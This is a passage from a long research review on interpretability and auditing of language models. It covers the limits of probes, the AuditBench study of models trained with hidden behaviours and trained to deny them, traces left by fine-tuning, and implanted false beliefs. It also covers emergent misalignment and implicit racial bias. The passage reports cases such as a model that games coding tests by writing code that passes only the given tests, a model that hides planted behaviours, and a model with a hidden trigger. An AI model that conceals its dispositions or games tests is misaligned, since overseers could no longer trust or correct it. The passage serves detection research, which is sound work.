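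### The wrong shape and the wrong concept

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of activations with a cutoff, so it can draw only a straight boundary. Suppose a network has two activations. When a property is absent, they are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1), and when it is present, they are (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) or (0, −3). The points form a small ring inside a large one. Both groups average (0, 0), so any weighted sum has the same average for both, and no choice of weights can put one whole group above the cutoff and the other below it. The sum of the squared activations is 1 for every point in the small ring and 9 for every point in the large one, so a probe that can compute this sum can separate the groups.

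Real networks represent some information in curved shapes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concentric rings for a word's position in a text, circles for days of the week and months, and spirals for numbers in addition. A linear probe may recover some information from a circle or a spiral, but it may miss the distinction the network relies on.

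Nadaf looked for states that affect a model's behaviour although decoders cannot read them. The study used *function vectors*. A function vector is the model's average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving opposites, minus its average activation on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. In ten of them, the vector worked although applying the model's own final scoring step to earlier layers did not find the correct answer at any layer. A more flexible probe found the answer in five of those ten. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites the other five as evidence that a representation can affect behaviour even though the probes tested cannot decode it.

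The evidence is weaker than that, because the scoring step was applied to activations without the added vector, and the answer may not yet have existed in them. Nadaf also concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than its answers. A decoder that looks for "cold", however flexible, would miss an instruction to give the opposite of "hot". These cases may therefore result more from searching for the wrong concept than from the shape of the representation.

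A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes linearly if the probe is trained on the wrong concept. The best-known example is the Othello network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022. Their non-linear probes could read the colour of the disc on each square, but linear probes did much worse, so the network seemed to encode the board non-linearly. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. According to Lee and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%.

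Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, so (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for black discs and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for white discs. Each pair averages (0, 0), so a linear probe cannot separate black from white, as with the rings. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which is why the earlier probes succeeded. The network had a simple linear code for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, which suited its task because the rules are the same for both players. The code seemed complex because the experimenters had labelled discs by colour.

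Nobody knows the right labels for training a probe to detect a presumption that doctors are men. A model might track which character in a story has authority and write that character as a man. A probe for "the doctor is a man" could then do badly even though the character's authority was easy to read from the model's activations.

### Questions that create their own answers

An inspector can ask the model about its commitments instead of probing it. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a question may create the commitment it seems to uncover, and uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of overlooking this possibility.

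Shkolnikov gave two open models a list of ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and required them to reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. But a language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so each model's activations at that point were the same too, and no run could already have contained its own choice. Because the activations did not vary, their entropy was zero, and so was their mutual information with any label.

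When the prompt instead told a model that its secret choice was number 8, the model later assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, so the models could keep a secret choice when they had one. The comparison also casts doubt on a study in which Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret several times and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model had only been told to choose, and almost none when the prompt had specified the choice.

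Suppose a model writes a story about a male surgeon, and an inspector then asks whether it had assumed from the start that the surgeon would be a man. If the model says yes, it may only be inferring this from the finished story. In Shkolnikov's tests, a model's explanation of a choice varied to match whichever option random sampling had produced.

The argument applies to choices that could differ between runs. If a model answers 7 more often than chance, its weights gave it that disposition before anyone asked. Asking the model is a fair test of such a disposition, but it cannot show that an earlier state already contained the answer. Probing avoids this problem only if the inspector adds no text, because an added instruction can change the state the probe reads, as it did with the truth directions that Poulis and colleagues studied.

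### What a perfect decoder would still miss

An inspector with an ideal decoder would still have to think of the right concept to ask about. Such a decoder would recover everything the activations carry about any concept the inspector could name, without learning to solve the task itself. It would have no learned blind spots, and it could read concepts encoded as rings or spirals. It would also recover "black" as easily as "mine". More flexible probes can bring real tools closer to this ideal, but they are also better at solving the task themselves, so they need stricter controls.

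Even this decoder could find no information about B's presumption in B's activations, because the presumption is the same on every input. It also couldn't show whether a network uses the information it does find. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates whether a probe can decode a signal from whether the model uses that signal to decide what to do. No decoder can establish the second by reading a single layer. For example, networks A and B could both carry the note about the base rate in identical first-layer activations. The decoder would then give identical results for both, even though only A's later weights use the note.

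Reading later layers would help, since A's log-odds change with the note and B's do not. But a layer can carry information that doesn't affect the answer, so an inspector has to change the activations or weights to find out what does. In B, for example, an inspector could adjust every answer to a 10% base rate by adding 2.4 to the log-odds, without decoding the presumption.

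## Whether trained-in behaviours leave readable traces

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden dispositions by training a known behaviour into a model. They can then check whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the behaviour can identify it, and which tools help.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They trained each copy of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

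The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from about 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Others learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, using a milder method for half and a more effective one for the rest, which gave four models for each behaviour.

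The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and set-up. They later corrected a fault in some models' training data and repeated the experiments. The figures below are from the repeated experiments and cover all 56 models.

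| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Batches of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that the tool begins and the model completes | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
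| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. Tools that read or alter activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders added little, as did the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final scoring step to an earlier layer. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering were the best of these tools, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

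Behaviours described in documents were easier to find than those demonstrated in conversations. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the more effective training. Because these groups differ in both how they learned the behaviour and how they were trained against disclosure, the next table compares described and demonstrated behaviours with the training against disclosure held equal. The first two rows cover models with the milder training, and the third averages over both kinds.

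| The agent's tools | Described behaviours | Demonstrated behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 40% | about 34% |
| Chat and a tool that reads or alters activations (average of five) | 47% | about 34% |
| Chat and batches of texts to continue | 85% | 31% |

The 31% is calculated from the study's overall rate of 58.0% and does not appear in the study itself. On models with the more effective training, the activation tools lowered the agent's success by 3.5 points for described behaviours and 3.8 points for demonstrated ones.

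### Described or merely practised

These results may reflect a difference between stated and unstated commitments. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 has learned a claim about PRISM-4, which it can act on when its instructions say that it is PRISM-4. A model trained only on conversations has learned the behaviour without being given a description of it. If tools find the first kind of behaviour more easily, perhaps that is because the model represents it explicitly.

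The experiment can't establish this, because the two groups differed in more than whether the training text stated the behaviour. There were about 13 times as many documents as demonstrations, and half of the conversations had nothing to do with the behaviour. The groups also overlapped, because even the models trained on documents were also trained on examples of the behaviour. The researchers included 1,000 demonstrations when training the models against disclosure, to keep the behaviour from fading.

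The tables suggest another explanation, that models reproduce the text they learned from. The gap between described and demonstrated behaviours is only six or seven points with chat alone. It grows to more than 50 when the agent can give the model batches of texts to continue, the tool closest in format to training on documents. A model trained on 40,000 reports about PRISM-4 may simply write part of another one. The agent can learn from this what the model was trained on, but the state that produces the report may not be what drives the behaviour.

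Training on conversations can also leave such traces. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages instead, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. With the milder training against disclosure, the agent discovered the favouritism this way in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

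The models trained on documents also admitted their behaviour more readily, even after training against disclosure. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models' self-reports, which are a poor guide to what they represent. Learning a behaviour only from conversations doesn't rule out self-description either, since some models trained this way admitted their behaviour under pressure before they were trained against disclosure.

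Finally, the agent often used its tools badly. It never used the simpler text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its sparse-autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A low score for an activation tool is therefore weak evidence that the activations held nothing useful. The activations clearly held useful information in one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles.

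### Subtracting the original model

None of AuditBench's set-ups let the agent compare a model with the original it came from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an agent the results of such a comparison. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at a middle layer. For each of the first five positions j in the text, they computed

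δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned, j − h_original, j)

Although the web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the topic of the fine-tuning appeared when the researchers translated the average difference into words or steered the model with it. For example, one model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its average difference translated into words such as "culinary", and when the researchers steered with it, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a baking method.

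Another result is harder to explain as leftover text. One model was trained only on number sequences, chosen by a method that earlier research had found makes a model favour cats. The training examples did not mention cats, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top words. This is only one model, but it shows that a preference can leave a readable trace even if the training data never stated it.

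The researchers tested the method on 33 models. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had been fine-tuned for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had roughly the right idea. With the differences and five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the differences, it did so on only 39%, even with fifty questions. It scored at least 4 on 30% with the differences and on 1% without them.

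Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by encoding cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Three models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text. The third had changed so much that replacing almost any part of its activations did damage.

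If this explanation is right, more varied training should weaken the trace. Adding one piece of web text for every ten training documents reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent scored above 2 on average, although the models also learned the false facts less well, some much less. Half of AuditBench's conversations were ordinary, which could explain part of the difficulty with demonstrated behaviours. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Learning a presumption about doctors from a vast range of text is more like that broad training than like training on documents about cakes.

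### A constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple mechanism that could leave a readable trace. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one task, they trained the model always to choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without telling it which was which. The model could then identify itself as risk-taking or cautious.

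The researchers measured what the additional weights contributed to the activations at the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of two texts, a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared every pair of these 40 contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. Almost all the values were close to 1 or −1, so the additional weights did little more than add varying amounts of one vector. Adding an extracted vector to the original model could reproduce the behaviour, though less reliably than fine-tuning. Vectors that the researchers trained directly did at least as well as fine-tuning on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

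A constant vector is easy to see when two models are compared and hard to see within one. Let h(x) be the original model's activation on input x, and suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to it every time:

h′(x) = h(x) + c

Comparing two inputs within the fine-tuned model removes c:

h′(x₁) − h′(x₂) = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

Comparing the two models on one input isolates it:

h′(x) − h(x) = c

For example, suppose the original activations on two inputs are (1, 3) and (4, 0), and c is (0, 5). The fine-tuned activations are then (1, 8) and (4, 5). Moving from the first input to the second changes the activations by (3, −3) in both models, so this change does not reveal the fine-tuning. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's gives c, (0, 5), on either input.

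The same algebra shows what happens to a linear probe. On the fine-tuned model it computes

Wh′ + b = Wh + (Wc + b)

A probe with weights W and constant term b that worked on the original model will give identical answers on the fine-tuned one if b is reduced by Wc, where c is the planted vector. W can stay the same, so a new probe for some other property can absorb the planted vector into its constant term without revealing it. Network B's −4.6 presented the same difficulty, as it could not be probed because it never varied. That constancy is also why Minder and colleagues could find a topic in text that had nothing to do with it.

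The cancellation is exact only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers can turn a constant into something that depends on the input. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, t + c − 1), where t is 1 if the prompt contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise, and c is now a single number. With c = 0, the unit always outputs 0. With c = 0.8, it outputs 0.8 when the phrase is present and 0 when it is absent, so adding a constant has created a conditional behaviour. Similarly, in the task with the hidden trigger, Wang and colleagues found that adding a vector to the last token of every prompt made the model choose risky options only when the trigger was present. An inspector could in principle see this variation in later layers, but only if some test prompts contained the trigger.

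It is less clear whether such a vector is an explicit representation. The words closest to the cautious model's vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represented the relevant concepts and used them in several tasks, and that the vector pushes the activations towards those concepts. If so, the commitment could be explicit by Cummins's criterion even though a probe would miss it.

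Other results fit this explanation less well. In tasks where the model had to learn an unnamed function or city, the extracted vectors had no readable meaning. When the researchers trained a vector for the same function five times, the results pointed in quite different directions. They also added these vectors only to the code name standing for the function or city, so the effect was not constant across the text. A single vector also has limits. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, found that trained vectors came close to full fine-tuning on most tests, and that LoRA closed the gaps that remained.

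### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also look for a known trait, using a direction they have prepared in advance. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers prompt a model to act out a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. They keep the answers that succeed and subtract the average activations:

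v = average h when evil − average h when harmless

Steering a model with its vector for evil makes it act more evil, and researchers monitor fine-tuning by measuring shifts along that vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors like this one from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model. Usable vectors first appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

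A model that can act out evil on request will have a direction for evil in its activations whether or not it is disposed to be evil, so finding the direction shows only that the model has the ability. To detect the disposition, an inspector has to measure how far the model's activations lie along that direction during ordinary use, and compare this with a model that lacks the disposition.

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features before and after such fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment had responded, in pre-training data, to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers called it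 a "toxic persona" feature. The version published in 2026 reports that the feature also predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restores good behaviour.

Training can also make a feature less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models, relative to control models, was associated with a helpful assistant. Restoring it by steering brought the misalignment score below 1%. Someone inspecting only the misaligned model would have had little reason to notice that this feature had become less active.

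Some features may change in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice simply because the training data is about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a control that cancels these changes.

Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned separately on different harmful subjects had similar directions for misalignment, and that a direction from one could suppress misbehaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir tested whether such models also share components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top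 five in all three models.

To check whether these heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on harmful advice about | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
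| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and all three models came from the same original, which may be why they changed in the same places. More than half of the misbehaviour remained in the medical model, so other components must also contribute, but in the finance and sports models the effect was much larger than that of random replacement. The harmful advice did not have to state a general rule about behaving badly for a few shared components to account for much of the general tendency.

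### How deeply a model believes what it has read

The documents in AuditBench described a behaviour, and it is uncertain whether the models came to hold those descriptions as beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this question for plain factual claims. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways:

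- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. It should also allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives when the model reviews its own answer, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
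- **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations for the false claim resemble its activations for claims it learned to be true in the usual way.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing selected weights directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each document, the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the fact when asked unrelated questions.

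They tested internal representation in two ways. The first test applied a *standard* truth probe, trained on general knowledge, to the implanted facts. The second, harder test used an *adversarial* probe trained on examples that included other implanted facts, both true and false, so it could use any difference that consistently marked the false ones. They ran this second test on a smaller Llama model.

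| How the fact was implanted | Used in other tasks | Survives challenge | Standard probe reads it as true | Adversarial probe takes it for true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, most facts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Documents, plausible recent events | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Documents, subtle technical errors | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Documents, blatant errors | Less often | Less often | Less often | No |

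The measures agree best on plausible events that the model learned from documents. Facts such as a golfer's invented refusal to join a new league could pass all the tests. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did little to weaken beliefs learned from documents. Facts learned this way also meet Evans's test for belief, because the model combines them with its other knowledge to reach new conclusions. Direct editing did poorly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, which weakens the case for treating an edited fact as a single state that the model uses for every related answer.

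The measures disagree when the fact comes from a prompt. The standard probe classifies the claim as true, and the model uses it in other tasks, but the model often abandons it when challenged. A "true" result from the probe can therefore reflect a claim in the current text rather than a lasting commitment. An inspector would have to remove the text, or argue against it, to tell which.

They also disagree about subtle errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The model behaves as if it believes the claim, but an adversarial probe can distinguish it from a true one. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the model secretly disbelieves the claim. One adversarial probe they examined relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing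 surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected their style. Including true facts implanted in the same way controlled for some such differences, but perhaps not for the words expressing surprise.

Even behavioural tests can give conflicting results when a model has been trained on blatantly false claims. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. An inspector who gave the model only one of these tasks would have wrongly predicted its behaviour on the other.

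## A bias that grew when the relevant concept was less represented

Social bias in a language model, like the implanted belief in a false law of gravity, can appear in one task and not in another. A model may reject a stereotype when asked about it, then apply it in a task that doesn't mention it. Researchers looked for the internal cause of this difference in Meta's Llama 3 models and found that bias was greater when the models represented race less.

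### Explicit and implicit measures

Psychologists measure *explicit* bias by asking people openly what they think of a group, and *implicit* bias by inferring people's associations from how they perform some other task. For example, the Implicit Association Test times people as they sort words into categories, on the assumption that they are faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a long debate about what this test captures, and only weak correlations between explicit and implicit measures. "Explicit" here describes how the question is asked, so a model can show explicit bias without explicitly representing the stereotype.

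Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the implicit test for language models. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group words, such as "black" or "white", after each. Their score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

bias = (share of group a's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group b's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

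A score of 0 means no association. GPT-4 gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white", which scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum. In a sample answer about school subjects, it gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences and "boy" the reverse, which scores 0.43. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. In one benchmark, when the questions gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly chose neither 98% of the time.

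The associations also predicted decisions. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job. When it did a word test and then made a decision in the same prompt, each extra point of bias on the test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This may overstate the connection, because the two tasks closely resembled each other and the model could see its earlier answers. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's activations and could only guess at the cause.

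### What alignment did to the answers

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), including Bai, looked for a cause in open models. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its *aligned* version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In the implicit prompt, they listed two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the explicit prompt, they asked how far the model agreed with a statement making the same kind of pairing. Other prompts contrasted pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or words for innocence with words for guilt.

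An unbiased model should reject every explicit statement and score 0%. The implicit prompts force a choice, so an unbiased model would give the negative word to "black" half the time and score 50%.

Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13%, but it raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, nearly tripling its distance from 50%. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored 38.5%, which means it gave the negative word more often to the name associated with white people. When they began the prompt with "Consider black and white purely as colors", the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction.

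The pairs were not perfectly matched, because one of the four explicit wordings mentioned "black people" and "white people" and the implicit prompts did not. Some of the difference between the explicit and implicit scores may therefore come from mentioning people rather than from asking openly.

### Race or colour?

The scores suggest that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless something indicated race. To test this, Sun and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They did this on Llama 3 8B, a smaller model in the same family:

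1. They ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved its activations for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. They had chosen "something" because it made the two answers almost equally likely.
3. They asked again, but replaced the activations for "something" at layer 2 with the saved ones.
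4. They recorded how far each probability moved, and averaged the changes over all the layers that the saved activations came from.

The *race-blind score* is the change for colour minus the change for race:

r = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

For example, if patching raised the probability of "color" from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowered that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.31, the score would be 0.10 − (−0.09) = 0.19. A positive score means the saved activations pushed the answer towards colour, and a negative score means they pushed it towards race.

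| Words in the original prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| "Black" and "white", introduced as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" scored almost the same in an ordinary word list as when the prompt presented them as colours, while names scored very differently. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment gives a model safeguards that respond to race, and that these stay inactive when the model doesn't represent race, leaving the association unchecked.

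They interpret the base model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represents both meanings equally. But its scores are near zero in every row, even for names like DeShawn, which have no colour meaning. The base model had no training in answering questions, so the test may not work well on it. The evidence that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour is therefore stronger than the evidence that alignment made it do so.

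A second method, which has the same weakness, inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe that activation in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74% less often than the base model's, which fits the patching result. But they also mentioned race 60% less often on explicit prompts, so alignment may have changed how readily the model talks about race as well as what it represents.

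The behavioural contrast comes from the 70B model, but the patching scores come from the 8B model. The aligned 8B model had an explicit bias of 61.1%, so it did not show the 70B model's split between fair opinions and biased associations. There seems to be no published replication that measures both the behavioural contrast and the patching scores in the same model.

### Putting race back

If missing race representations cause the bias, restoring them should reduce it. Sun and colleagues saved the aligned 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then substituted them for the activations of the same words in implicit prompts. This is a form of steering, though steering usually adds to activations rather than replacing them. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association of "black" with weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing activations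 worked best in early layers and had little or no effect when done only after layer 18.

Part of this fall from 97.3% could have occurred because replacing the activations disrupted the model. A model too disrupted to follow the associations would choose at random and score about 50%, so any disruptive replacement should lower the score. Substituting activations from "Color: black and white" would have been a useful control, but the researchers don't report one.

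The effect of their other intervention is harder to explain as damage to the model. They fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" received answers about race. Implicit bias fell to 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random choice, and the model began to mention racial perspectives when it answered word lists that were not in its training data. (The paper's introduction attributes this 54.9-point drop to injecting activations, but it came from fine-tuning.) Fine-tuning only the early layers worked about as well and also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. However, the training answers discussed discrimination as well as race; one answer, for example, was that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. The model may have improved because it learned to bring up unfairness, and not only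 because it learned to recognise race.

### Was it a bias about race?

A sceptic could say that the model was associating colours all along. A model could learn from text that black is the colour of mourning and of villains' hats without linking this to people. The colour instruction barely changed the score, which supports this reading, as do the patching results.

Sun and colleagues accept much of it, writing that the models relate the colour black to negative concepts and that the origin of this link is unknown. They still call the result racial bias because they count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for judging an output, since a user who reads "guilty – black" can't see how the model interpreted the word, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the model will treat people. A score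 of 91.4% on a list of colours is weak evidence of what the model would write about a Black defendant, and the result with names suggests that the model would not put him at a disadvantage on this task.

The colour reading can't explain all of Bai and colleagues' results. "Girl" and "boy" are not colours, and GPT-4 also recommended lower-status jobs to applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names. But failure to represent a social category, the explanation in *Aligned but Blind*, can't explain all of them either. A model almost certainly represents "girl" as referring to gender, yet no safeguard stopped GPT-4 from assigning the humanities to girls.

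A simpler explanation is that alignment training never covered word lists. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of Bai's study, Jessica (2024) argued that fine-tuning changes a model's responses only to a certain range of inputs, so biased answers outside that range are unsurprising. This may well be why implicit tests find so much bias. But it doesn't explain why the score was 53 points lower with names, since those prompts were also word lists.

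If the model barely represents race on these prompts, a probe for a racial belief would find little, even though the model still pairs "black" with guilt. The model may nevertheless have represented whatever drove its answers. For example, it may have represented the colour black as bad, which Sun and colleagues did not probe for. Similarly, in the Othello network, a search for the wrong concept made a simple encoding look complicated.

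In these interventions, the bias shrank when a related concept was strengthened, whereas many methods for reducing bias try to remove such concepts. An inspector should therefore also check for concepts that ought to be active on an input but are not. The same check is relevant to the misaligned models in which OpenAI found a weakened helpful-assistant feature.

### When a model does recognise the group

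If safeguards respond to race, a model should behave differently when it recognises race. Later studies mostly find that it does, though not always for the better. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they favoured Black and female candidates, which fits the 38.5% score with names. The same models penalised disabled candidates, and alignment shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. So representing a protected group doesn't ensure that alignment helps it.

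*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports another counterexample, in which adding a representation of race introduced a racial difference. When a small Google model read a clinical note that did not mention the patient's race, steering it with a sparse-autoencoder feature for "Black" made it describe the patient as African American and changed its predictions of whether the patient would become violent.

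Asking openly doesn't always activate a safeguard either. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models and concluded that they resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, though their figures show a less clear divide. When asked to choose between members of different groups for a position of authority or a resource, the models refused only 16.1% of the time on average, and 98% of the choices they made were stereotypical. When asked to complete sentences, they refused less often, but a smaller share of their answers, 81.5%, was stereotypical. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. Their score excludes refusals, so it doesn't measure how much protection refusing gives.

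*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later evidence that safeguards depend on recognising particular words. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using a report from another participant. They first rated the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because it means the participant is equally likely to report red whichever urn the chip came from. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model discarded reports by giving this rating 46% of the time when the participant was described as Black and 9% of the time when the participant was described as white. When models did assess the participant, they rated the one described as Black as slightly more reliable, so an audit of those ratings alone would have missed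 the problem.

When justifying these decisions, the models mentioned race for "Black" but not for its Spanish translation "negro", and they mentioned a protected identity for "indígena" but never for "Indigenous". Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models apply their fairness norms to words rather than to groups. The experiment measured only answers, so it does not show whether the models failed to represent the group when they read "Indigenous" or represented it but did not react. Running the patching test on an open model with the same words could help to distinguish these possibilities.

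## What behavioural tests can establish

The urn study measured only answers. Well-chosen behavioural tests might show that a model has a disposition, but researchers disagree about whether they can also show if one mechanism or many produce it.

### Finks and masks

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. The *simple conditional analysis* therefore treats a claim about a disposition as one about what would happen:

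x is disposed to do R in condition S if and only if x would do R if S occurred.

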